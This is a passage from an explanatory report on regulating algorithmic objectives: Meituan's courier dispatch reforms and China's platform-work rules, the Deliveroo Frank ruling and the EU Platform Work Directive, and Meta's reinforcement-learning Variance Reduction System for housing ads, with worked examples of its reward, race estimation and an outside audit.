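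Abolishing the fine also does not change the dispatcher's objective, which can still penalize a match for lateness even when lateness no longer reduces the courier's pay.

Meituan has also added a reward for safe riding. 陆 (2026) reports in *百万骑手将用上“等灯停表”，算法枷锁能否靠技术松绑？* that the company set aside 100 million yuan in 2025 for couriers who don't run red lights. One courier in Shanghai received more than 500 yuan and said he could stop at every red light and still arrive on time.

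### Stopping the clock at red lights

Since April 2022 Meituan has estimated the wait at red lights on a route and added it to the deadline in advance. Such an estimate is right only on average, so if it allows 40 seconds for a junction and the courier waits 100, the courier has 60 fewer seconds to ride. 虎嗅网's *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026) describes the newer method, which pauses the clock during the actual wait, as moving the prediction error from the courier to the platform.

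Meituan and the Suzhou police launched the first full version on 31 July 2026, at about 1,100 junctions. The police supply live signal data, and the app combines it with the courier's position, direction and route to recognise a wait at a red light. On 17 August, Wuxi extended the pause to all 4,253 of its junctions with signals. On one early trip in Beijing, a courier met three red lights in 2.7 kilometres, and the app excluded more than four minutes from his delivery time.

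The average gain is smaller, at about two minutes per order in Suzhou after two weeks, according to Meituan. For Beijing, 新华社's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026) cites company figures showing an average of 45 seconds added to each of 4.24 million orders between 13 August and 5 November. The total is about 53,000 hours, but 45 seconds may not help much when a courier is five minutes behind. Couriers told the agency's reporters that some junctions were missing. Others had not turned the feature on because it works only with the platform's own navigation and they preferred another map.

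Meituan's competitor Taobao Flash Sale prefers longer deadlines overall. A manager there argued for a minimum time for every order, allowances for stairs and lifts as well as red lights, and an easier way for couriers to appeal. Some cities are testing a 30-minute minimum, which the manager said had restrained competition over speed.

A minimum deadline covers every cause of delay, including those no sensor can detect, and stops one company from gaining customers by promising 25 minutes. But it doesn't help with an order that already has a 45-minute deadline. The red-light pause also helps on long trips, but it covers only one cause of delay. A regulator could reasonably require both because they solve different problems.

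### Where the extra minutes go

A dispatcher can use up the extra time before the courier benefits from it. Suppose an order could go to either of two couriers, and each minute of lateness and each kilometre of extra travel carries a penalty of 1. Courier A already has three orders and would ride an extra 0.5 km and deliver two minutes late. Courier B is free and would arrive on time but ride an extra 2 km.

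| Deadline | Cost of choosing A | Cost of choosing B | Who gets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | B |
| Two minutes longer | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | A |

With the longer deadline, Courier A carries four orders and has no spare time on the new one. The platform saves 1.5 km of travel. Courier A may welcome the extra pay, but the two added minutes have made delivery more efficient, not safer.

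The red-light pause happens after the assignment, so it would enter this comparison only if the system predicted it. It could still affect assignments through the adaptive weights. If paused time no longer counts as lateness, the on-time rate rises, the shortfall from the target shrinks, and the weight on lateness falls. The dispatcher then gives more priority to saving distance, which often means giving one courier more orders at once.

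虎嗅网 raises the same concern about combined orders and proposes tracking how often they occur, how many orders couriers deliver per hour, and what they earn. 袁 (2026), an economist at Zhejiang University, warns in *外卖骑手“等灯停表* against giving couriers more time while adding pressure elsewhere, for example by lowering pay per order. He argues that safety should be a constraint that the system can't trade away for speed.

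One possible remedy is to use two deadlines. The dispatcher would assign orders using the original deadline, and the company would judge the courier by the longer one. In the example, Courier B would get the order and have two minutes to spare. This would add 1.5 km of travel for the platform, which is roughly what it takes to preserve the courier's extra time. A cap on simultaneous orders would be simpler to check, but it would block combinations that are easy to deliver, such as four meals for one office building.

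Meituan may also use the data in couriers' favour. 陆 reports that Meituan's dispatcher could give new orders first to couriers with more time available. Whether it does so consistently depends on how heavily it weights available time relative to distance.

### Negotiating the algorithm

Until 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves how to carry out the official guidance. In March that year, China's official trade union federation, the labour ministry and two business federations issued trial guidance on who should negotiate platforms' work rules and algorithms, and how. The union federation held 68 meetings to collect workers' views and made late fines, unclear commissions and weak appeals processes central topics.

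By 10 November 2026, 18 major platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale agreed to abolish late fines. The ride-hailing companies DiDi and T3 wrote the local hourly minimum wage into their agreements. The parcel company SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income, and T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. The federation plans a second round of local negotiations and a system to monitor compliance.

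The labour ministry published draft rules on 8 October that would go further. The 54 articles, summarised in Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026), would make algorithmic discrimination illegal and require platforms to explain the basic principles of their algorithms to workers. A person would have to review serious decisions such as banning an account. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) reports that analysts warn financial pressure, varied working arrangements and weak enforcement could limit the rules' effect.

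The Chinese measures alter different parts of the calculation:

| Measure | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Looser deadlines | Fewer orders count as late | The number of orders a courier carries |
| No late fines | Lateness no longer reduces pay directly | Lateness in the dispatcher's score |
| Red-light pause | The deadline moves by the measured wait | Time lost to lifts, stairs and gates |
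| 30-minute minimum | Short deadlines get a floor | Longer deadlines |
| Hourly minimum wage | Earnings get a floor | How work is shared above the floor |
| Rest after four hours | The system blocks some assignments | The pace of work before the break |
| Human review of bans | A person checks the decision | The score that led to it |

How much a negotiation can change depends on who represents the couriers. China Labour Bulletin's *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023) argued that policy could not keep up with the platforms' violations and that the official union was still making only a token effort. Sheehan and Du report that the police detained couriers who tried to organise strikes independently. The union's role may have become more substantial since then, because the 2026 agreements contain more specific promises than the 2021 guideline did, but couriers who dislike the agreements have no independent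 union.

### What the evidence shows about accidents and pay

Most of the evidence for the reforms comes from the companies and the state. Meituan reports that red-light running in Suzhou kept declining, that most customers noticed no difference, and that some couriers accepted more orders. It also reports that four years of adding estimated waits did not slow deliveries, and that customers' experience was stable during the points trials. These claims are plausible, but Meituan has an interest in the results and chooses which measures to publish.

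Independent surveys and accident counts from before the guideline provide only a baseline for couriers' safety and working hours. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) cites 117 road accidents involving parcel and food couriers in Shanghai in 2017, which killed 9 people and injured 134. Caixin cites a 2020 study by a legal aid centre in Beijing, which found that more than 95% of food couriers worked over eight hours a day and 28% worked twelve. A 2018 university survey found that couriers in Beijing averaged 11.4 hours a day.

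A useful evaluation would compare accidents, near misses and traffic violations per 10,000 orders and per 100 kilometres, as 袁 proposes, together with working hours and income. Both denominators matter because accidents per order can fall while accidents per kilometre rise if couriers carry more orders on each trip. The red-light pause reached different junctions at different times, so researchers could also compare connected junctions with similar ones not yet connected. This would help separate the pause's effect from that of stricter policing or better weather.

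China's injury insurance scheme for platform workers could supply some of the data. It had enrolled 34.59 million people by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), and it pays workers who are hurt while carrying out an order, even if they have no employment contract. Its records would not include minor accidents that nobody claims for.

A similar problem arises with pay. A platform that abolishes fines can recover the money by paying couriers slightly less per order. If a courier delivers 1,000 orders a month and used to lose 100 yuan a month in fines, a cut of 0.1 yuan per order cancels the gain. Hourly income after expenses would show that the courier is no better off, which a count of abolished fines would miss.

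### Deliveroo's Frank and the missing reasons

The best-known European case concerned a much simpler calculation, which did not require reinforcement learning. Deliveroo's Italian system, called Frank, determined when riders could book shifts for the following week. Booking opened on Mondays at 11 am, 3 pm and 5 pm, and the riders with the best records could book first. The records covered reliability (whether riders turned up for the shifts they had booked) and availability on weekend evenings, the busiest times. Cancelling less than 24 hours before a shift lowered the reliability score.

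Suppose three riders each booked ten shifts and missed two. One overslept, one had a fever and one was on strike. All three score 80% for reliability, so they may have to book after a colleague who scored 100%. By then the busiest shifts may be taken, which makes it harder for them to improve their availability scores and get back to the front of the queue.

On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that this was discriminatory. Unions affiliated with the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, had brought the case. The court found that a rule that treats everyone identically can still discriminate indirectly if it disadvantages people who exercise a protected right. It awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system in Italy before the ruling.

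The obvious correction is to leave protected absences out of the score. The rider who had a fever and the rider who went on strike would then each score 100%, for attending eight of eight relevant shifts, and the rider who overslept would stay at 80%. But the platform would have to know why someone was absent, and health and union activity are among the most sensitive facts an employer can hold. A safer design would let riders mark an absence as protected without giving the category, with occasional checks by someone outside the dispatch team, though some riders would abuse this. Dropping the score avoids the problem completely, but it also removes a reward for turning up, and absences affect customers and the colleagues who have to cover the shift.

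Italy's data protection authority applied privacy law to similar systems. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. It objected, among other things, that the companies told riders too little about how the algorithms worked and had too few safeguards to ensure that the results were accurate and fair. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over how it handled the data of more than 35,000 riders.

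Legal pressure continued in 2026, although on different grounds. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that judges in Milan put both companies' Italian businesses under court supervision over labour exploitation. In August, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The Platform Work Directive

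The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to replace some of this litigation with general rules. These are the articles that most affect automated management:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 5 | If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise |
| 7 | Platforms may not process data on emotional states or private conversations, collect data while someone is off duty, predict union activity, or infer traits such as health or ethnicity |
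| 8 | Platforms must assess the effect of their systems on data protection and ask workers for their views |
| 9 | Platforms must disclose which automated systems they use, the main factors in their decisions and how much each factor matters |
| 10 | People must oversee the systems and evaluate their effects at least every two years, and only a person may suspend or close an account |
| 11 | Workers can get an explanation of important decisions and ask for a review, with a reply within two weeks |
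| 12 | Platforms must assess safety risks and may not use automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers |
| 13 | Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about new systems and major changes |

Some of these protections depend on employment status. Articles 7 to 11 largely cover self-employed couriers too, but the safety duties in Article 12 protect people with an employment relationship. The presumption in Article 5 therefore affects safety as well as pay. The effect on pay alone could be large. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, most of whom the platforms treat as self-employed. After expenses, they earned less than €4 an hour, roughly a third of the minimum wage.

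Article 9 works better for a fixed formula than an adaptive one. Deliveroo could have explained how much reliability and weekend work counted. A platform using Meituan's method could change its weights every 30 seconds, so any list of them would soon be out of date. A useful disclosure would have to give the targets and the rule that adjusts the weights, because managers express their preferences through those.

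Article 12 comes closest to addressing the problem of delivery deadlines in China, because it covers pressure from any source, whether a countdown, a points scheme or a fourth order. But a designer has to choose a measure of "undue pressure" before training a dispatcher to avoid it. The measure could be the average speed a courier would need to deliver everything on time, with a limit set below the legal maximum. A shield could then refuse any order that raises the required speed above 20 km/h, such as one that would leave the courier 6 km to ride in 12 minutes, which requires 30 km/h.

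Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, although about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December. A courier generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until national laws are in place, most couriers have to rely on existing employment, discrimination and data protection law.

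The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It classes a system as high-risk if it allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. That would probably include a dispatcher that favours couriers with high acceptance rates, but perhaps not one that considers only location and time. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category of system.

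### Changing the objective, prohibiting the effect, requiring a person

China's approach of changing deadlines and penalties applies to every order immediately. When the clock stops at a red light, the courier doesn't need to complain, prove anything or find a lawyer. The weakness is that the rest of the objective stays the same. A dispatch algorithm that still minimises distance will use up any time a longer deadline adds, even if nobody intended that. Regulators who change one term at a time may therefore have to keep finding the next one to change, and they need the company's data to see where couriers are now under pressure.

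A prohibition on effects avoids this by leaving the method to the company. Deliveroo could satisfy the Bologna court by fixing, replacing or abolishing its score, as long as strikers and sick riders no longer lost out. Such a rule also covers learned systems whose reasoning is hard to describe. However, somebody has to detect the effect, and that takes records from many riders, because one rider sees only a late booking time. Courts also act slowly, and a company that has to guess what "undue pressure" means may do too little or abandon a harmless practice.

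Human review suits rare and serious decisions. A suspended courier can explain that a road was closed or that the app had failed, which the formula may not have anticipated. But human review can't govern ordinary dispatching, because spending one minute on each of Meituan's 60 million daily orders would take 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers may also approve whatever the system recommends, especially if the company measures how many cases they close.

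These approaches can work together, and China and Europe both now use more than one of them. China's draft rules add human review and a ban on algorithmic discrimination to its changes in deadlines and pay. The Directive also allows for changes to the objective, since a platform that finds a high risk of discrimination under Article 10 must correct the system or stop using it.

A company can also find faults in its objective by counting how reviews end. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. A reversal rate that high is a reason to change the rule that triggers deactivations, because each reversal restores only one person's account and workers who never appeal stay locked out.

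## Housing advertisements: a legal settlement turned into a reward

The EU's Platform Work Directive leaves companies to decide how to measure "undue pressure". In the United States, a 2022 settlement between the government and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, led to an agreed formula for measuring unequal delivery of housing advertisements and a limit on how many ads may exceed a given level of inequality. Meta then trained a reinforcement learning program whose reward is calculated from the counts used in the formula.

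### How an ad finds an unequal audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook decides who may see the ad, such as adults within 15 miles of a flat. Meta decides which of them actually do. Each time a user reaches a space for an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give each ad's score as

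> total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user acts + ad quality

In an invented example, a landlord bids $10 per click and the ad's quality score is 0.05. Meta's model predicts a 3% chance that Anna will click and a 2% chance that Ben will. The ad scores 0.35 for Anna and 0.25 for Ben. If the best competing ad scores 0.30 for both, only Anna sees the landlord's ad. When predicted clicks differ on average between men and women, or between Black and White users, the audience becomes unequal even if nobody intended it.

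Before the settlement, ProPublica described research which found that Facebook's ad delivery depended on an ad's image and text as well as the advertiser's instructions. Some advertisers could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried. Meta (2023) accepts that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even when advertisers cannot target by sex, age or postcode.

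### Disparate impact and the case against Meta

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including its advertising, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Choosing tenants by race is disparate treatment. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, and courts usually examine it in three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice causes such harm. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to meet that need. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate impact claims.

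The harm in the landlord's case would be that eligible men rarely see the ad. Meta could answer that predicting clicks makes ads useful and pays for the service. The dispute would then depend on whether another delivery method could achieve both with a smaller gap between eligible men and other eligible users, which is largely an engineering question.

The US government sued Meta on 21 June 2022, in what the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes as its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Act. It objected to three practices:

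- Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits.
- It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly by using those traits.
- Its delivery algorithms relied partly on the same traits to decide who in the eligible audience saw an ad.

The case therefore combined disparate impact with disparate treatment, since an algorithm that uses sex or race as an input is not neutral.

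The two sides settled the day the government sued. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the law allowed. Meta also had to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, offer housing advertisers no targeting options that describe protected traits, and build a system to reduce disparities in ad delivery. No court ruled on whether the old delivery algorithm was legal.

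### From a duty to a percentage

The settlement compares two shares. Both count impressions, and one impression is one showing of an ad to one user.

> delivery ratio = this ad's impressions in a group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

> eligible ratio = impressions of any ad received by eligible people in the group over 30 days ÷ impressions of any ad received by everyone eligible over 30 days

The eligible ratio can differ from the group's share of people. If 1,000 eligible women each saw 60 ads in the past month and 1,000 eligible men each saw 40, the eligible ratio for women is 60%, although women are half of the eligible people. This makes some sense because Meta can show an ad only when someone is using its services, but a person who rarely logs in has little effect on the ratio. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that a fairness goal should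 not depend on past ad delivery at all.

The gap between the two ratios is what the settlement calls the variance, a different quantity from variance in statistics:

> variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so the ad would match its eligible audience if 10% of its impressions moved from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

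In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on targets. The full list, as Imana and colleagues report it, gives the minimum share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
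| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These numbers make it possible to check whether Meta meets the duty, but they cover only part of it. They leave out disability, religion, family status and combinations of traits. For example, if an audience consists equally of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, Meta could show an ad only to Black men and White women and still score zero on both measures.

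The formula also treats a gap of 10 percentage points the same for large and small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10%, an ad that no Black user sees can have a variance of exactly 10% and pass. That ad would fail the stricter 5% limit, but Meta may exceed that limit for 39% of its larger ads.

### What the controller sees and does

Meta responded to the settlement with the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers, all at Meta, call it the first large-scale deployed system that pursues fairness for several protected traits in online advertising. VRS corrects bids after the click predictions are made and doesn't change the predictions themselves, so it belongs to the last of the five places where a requirement can enter.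 Its reward contains no revenue or engagement term.

The VRS makes a decision whenever a housing ad could be shown to a user. Its state includes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's behaviour. Meta produces the embedding with a model trained to predict ad clicks, and leaves out inputs that directly contain or derive from the protected traits. The state also includes the sign of the ad's current variance for each group, which shows whether the group has received too few or too many impressions. It doesn't include the size of the variance, so shortfalls of 1% and 20% are represented identically.

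In the basic version, the VRS either raises the ad's bid or leaves it unchanged. The new score is

> total bid = advertiser's part × multiplier + quality part

In the example above, the advertiser's part for Ben is $10 × 2% = 0.20. A multiplier of 1.25 would raise the ad's total to 0.30, tying it with its competitor, and a multiplier of 1.5 would raise it to 0.35, enough to win. Meta uses one fixed multiplier rather than calculating one for each auction. It is large enough that a housing ad would have ranked first in about 40% of past auctions.

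Another version lowers the bid wherever the basic version would leave it unchanged. It uses a fixed multiplier small enough that the ad would have been at the bottom in about 85% of past auctions. By these measures, the system is better at preventing a user from seeing an ad than at getting the ad shown. Imana and colleagues say the deployed system adjusts bids in both directions.

### The reward, worked through

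Meta groups impressions into batches of *k* and gives a reward only at the end of each batch:

> reward = −1 × sum over groups of (new impressions in the group × sign of the group's variance at the start)

The sign is −1 for a group with too few impressions and +1 for a group with too many. Each new impression therefore adds 1 to the reward if it goes to an underserved group and subtracts 1 if it goes to an overserved one. In an invented batch of ten impressions:

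| Group | Position at the start | New impressions | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Underserved | 4 | +4 |
| Hispanic | Underserved | 2 | +2 |
| White | Overserved | 3 | −3 |
| Other | Overserved | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | 10 | +2 |

This works much like the moving bonus in the same-day delivery simulation, except that the signs stay fixed until the batch ends, so ad delivery can overshoot slightly. If men are one impression short, the highest reward still comes from giving them all ten impressions in the batch.

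The advertiser's costs and the number of different people who see the ad do not affect the reward. Showing the ad ten times to one Black user earns 10, the same as showing it once to each of ten Black users. Fairness still trades off against the base metric, but the balance is set by the fixed multipliers rather than by the learner.

Meta has to work out which of the ten impressions in a batch earned the reward. It started with a simulator that replayed logged auctions with random bid adjustments, and kept only the batches in which every bid had been raised. A neural network scores each user in a batch, and is trained so that the scores add up to the batch's reward. Users who behave similarly appear in many batches, so the network gradually learns which kinds of user tend to raise the total. Meta also adds a mirrored copy of each batch, with the signs of the variance reversed, so that each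 group is underserved in as many examples as it is overserved.

The trained policy raises the bid if the user's score is positive. Suppose men are underserved and 80% of users with a certain embedding are men. The best estimate of such a user's score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the policy raises the bid. If women are underserved instead, the estimate is −0.6 and the policy leaves the bid unchanged.

The controller never receives a user's sex or race, but it can earn the reward only by inferring them from behaviour. This is awkward because the settlement was meant to remedy algorithms that allegedly relied on those traits. Under US law, using race to decide who gets an opportunity can be disparate treatment. The Justice Department accepted the design and concluded that it would substantially reduce the disparities, but another court or administration could disagree. It is hard to see how any version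 could correct the gap without direct or inferred information about who belongs to which group.

### Almost a bandit problem

Timmaraju and colleagues point out that the controller's choices do not affect which user arrives next, and that the signs change only after a batch ends. The task is therefore close to a contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which a learner sees a situation, acts and receives a reward, without influencing the next situation. The learner only needs to choose the best immediate action. They call standard methods such as Q-learning, which the same-day delivery dispatcher used, unnecessarily complex for this task.

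A van dispatcher has to plan because a van sent north cannot go south for an hour. Each impression of a housing ad uses up part of its budget, but the controller's state does not include the remaining budget. A controller that accounted for it could, for example, avoid an expensive correction in the morning if cheaper ones usually came up later. This would require planning, and it is relevant to the costs that Imana and colleagues found.

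### Noisy counts and guessed races

Calculating the reward requires counts of how many impressions each group received, which creates a privacy problem. Meta uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out from them what any one person did. Because each batch gets its own noise, the errors partly cancel as batches accumulate.

Suppose a batch has 10 impressions and the noise in a group's count is typically about 2. After 30 batches, the typical error is 2 × √30, or about 11 of 300 impressions (3.7%). After 100 batches, it is 20 of 1,000 (2%). Small ads are therefore harder to correct, which may partly explain why their targets are lower. Imana and colleagues note that Meta has published neither the real batch size nor the strength of the noise, so outsiders can't tell how much of a measured gap is random.

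Users state their own sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method developed at the RAND Corporation that combines census figures for surnames and postcodes:

> probability of a race ∝ share of that race among people with the surname × share of that race's population living in the postcode

Suppose, for simplicity, that 40% of people with a user's surname are Black and 60% are White. The user's postcode holds 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population. Multiplying each surname share by the matching postcode share gives a ratio of 0.4 × 0.03 to 0.6 × 0.01, or 2 to 1, so the estimated probability that the user is Black is 67%. Meta assigns people to a group at a threshold of 50%, so it would count this user as Black and would be wrong for about one in three such users.

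Errors of this kind tend to make ad delivery look more equal than it is. Suppose an audience is half Black and half White, but Black users receive 40% of an ad's impressions. The true variance is 10%. If the method misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other, it measures the Black share of impressions as 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, and the measured variance is 6%. An ad can therefore appear to meet the limit comfortably when it barely meets or exceeds it. Asking users for their race would be more accurate, but many would refuse, and Meta would hold a very sensitive record about those who agreed.

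### Two controllers and a tied vote

Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race. A single reward would have needed weights to combine the two goals, and designers usually find such weights by trial and error. Meta instead counts each controller's output as a vote and leaves the bid unchanged if there is a tie.

With only two controllers, both must favour a higher bid. Suppose women and Black users are both underserved:

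| User | Sex controller | Race controller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | Raise | Raise | Raise |
| Black man | No change | Raise | No change |
| White woman | Raise | No change | No change |
| White man | No change | No change | No change |

Each controller can therefore block the other's correction. In the version that can raise or lower bids, a "no change" decision lowers the bid. If this also applies to ties, as the published algorithm suggests, three of the four kinds of user become less likely to see the ad, including two that belong to an underserved group.

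Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the controller with the larger current gap, but equal votes worked best. Meta can add a controller for another trait without retraining the first two, although two of the three could then outvote the third.

### Meta's results

Meta tested both versions on live ads for two weeks. It counted the ads with at least 300 impressions whose variance exceeded 10%, and compared them with ads that had no correction. The table shows how much the share of such ads fell:

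| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raise and lower | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are large improvements, and Meta extended the system to all its US users for housing ads. The system performed worse in live use than in simulation, which Timmaraju and colleagues attribute to the demands of the live infrastructure and to auctions that the simulator could not fully reproduce.

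The percentages are relative to an unpublished starting point. If half of all ads exceeded the limit for race beforehand, a 54% reduction would leave 23% above it, more than the 19.9% the settlement allows for ads of this size. If 30% exceeded it, about 14% would remain. The results also omit clicks, costs and the number of people reached, so they do not show how much, if at all, fairness reduced ad performance.

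Meta says its policies already prohibited discrimination by advertisers and that the VRS goes further by bringing an ad's actual audience closer to the one the advertiser chose. Timmaraju and colleagues defend using the chosen audience as the baseline because it keeps ads relevant, since advertisers select people they can serve. An ad for a flat in Chicago, for example, should not go to users in Miami just to balance the audience. They also argue that even experts have struggled to define fairness in an ad auction. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a measurable definition, but it does not show that this definition gives people better access to housing.

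Under the settlement, the consultancy Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. It recalculated the variance of each ad from aggregate data that Meta supplied, and used synthetic data to test how sensitive the results were to noise and race estimates. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer does not run its own ads and receives no cost data. It can therefore catch arithmetic errors much more easily than errors in the underlying counts.

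### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues bought ads as ordinary customers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta can reject real housing ads that lack the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Six ads, two traits and three separate audiences gave 36 pairs.

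Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records to build audiences containing only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's region.

The VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs, the variance for race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 pairs the VRS brought it below 5%. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads.

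The researchers could not see the eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of the VRS ads instead. This could make the system look better than it is, because ads will usually be close to their own average. But the finding is much more convincing because that average, 42% Black and 58% White, was close to a separate estimate of 43% and 57%, based on how many voters Meta had matched to accounts.

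On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These figures largely measure the same loss, because the budget was fixed. If $20 used to reach 1,000 people and the cost rises by 12%, the same money reaches 893. Advertisers cannot see the adjustments, because Meta bids for them and reports neither the individual bids nor the multiplier.

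The paired ads went to different random audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so other advertisers' bids may have differed too. Random differences between audiences should mostly cancel over 36 pairs. The housing label could also affect delivery in some way unrelated to the VRS, and that effect would not cancel.

Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product ad on three audiences. Black users received 60–65% of the ad's impressions without the VRS, 43–44% when it carried the housing label, and 55–60% when it carried the job or credit label. Against the estimated baseline of 42%, the job and credit versions still had a variance above 10%. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for these ads and has published no other targets for them. Three tests of one ad are limited evidence, but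 they suggest that the mandatory housing version of the VRS is much stronger.

### When both groups see less

In the constructed depot example, a gap penalty could equalize two districts by leaving vans idle. Imana and colleagues looked for the same levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair product ad, which normally skews towards Black women. In four of the six, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it without a corresponding gain for the other.

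The reward does not prevent this, because it measures the balance of impressions and not how many people the ad reaches. The two multipliers may also contribute, since lowering a bid is more likely to lose an auction than raising it is to win one.

The harm from levelling down depends on what the ad offers. Suppose 600 women and 300 men see an ad for a flat, and a correction reduces this to 400 women and 290 men. Only one household can rent the flat, and men now make up 42% of the viewers instead of 33%, so their chance of getting it may have improved even though ten fewer men saw the ad. A university or an insurer has room for many more people, so the ten men who no longer see its ad lose an opportunity. In both cases, the advertiser pays the same for a smaller audience.

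The test cannot show what happens when the VRS acts on every housing ad at once. A user who is not shown one flat because of a lower bid might see another landlord's flat instead, or an ad for something other than housing. Meta could find out by counting how many different housing ads each group sees in a month. That count is arguably closer to what the Fair Housing Act protects than the balance of any single ad's audience.

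### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues trace some of these problems to the settlement itself. Meta could meet the terms while doing little for people looking for a home.

First, the terms count impressions, not people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half the impressions, so the variance is zero when the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad. The controller's reward would then count only the first showing to each person, and the system would need to record who had already seen the ad.

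Another gap is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally. The 81% target for race lets Meta exempt 19% of ads, which could be the largest ones. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads from 2024 with 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of impressions, and the largest 39%, the share Meta may exempt at the 5% limit, accounted for 90%. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and it shows what the terms allow, not what Meta has done. Setting separate targets for small and large ads would close the gap.

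The terms also permit levelling down, since they don't require Meta to maintain an ad's total audience. A regulator could add such a requirement, for example that average reach stay within 2% of what similar ads achieve without the VRS. Meta would then need a second constraint and would have to keep running some ads without the correction for comparison, knowingly leaving their delivery unequal. Ebadolahi adds that the costs of compliance should be visible to advertisers and as small as possible.

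### Dividing the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether the higher cost was unavoidable by trying a method that needs no learning. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the result with one $20 campaign under the VRS. Across 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in all the racial and sex groups in the great majority of cases, at a lower cost per person.

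Separate budgets for each demographic group matter at the third step of a disparate impact case because they suggest that a less discriminatory alternative exists. They are also much easier to explain to an advertiser than a neural network and two votes. Intersectional groups get their own budgets too, so Black women can't be left out of the audience while the totals for women and for Black users look acceptable.

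Equal spending buys equal reach only if each group costs the same to reach. If it costs $5 to reach 1,000 women and $10 to reach 1,000 men, spending $10 on each group reaches 2,000 women and 1,000 men. Running a separate campaign for each combination of Meta's two sex categories and four race categories would also split a small landlord's budget into eight very small campaigns.

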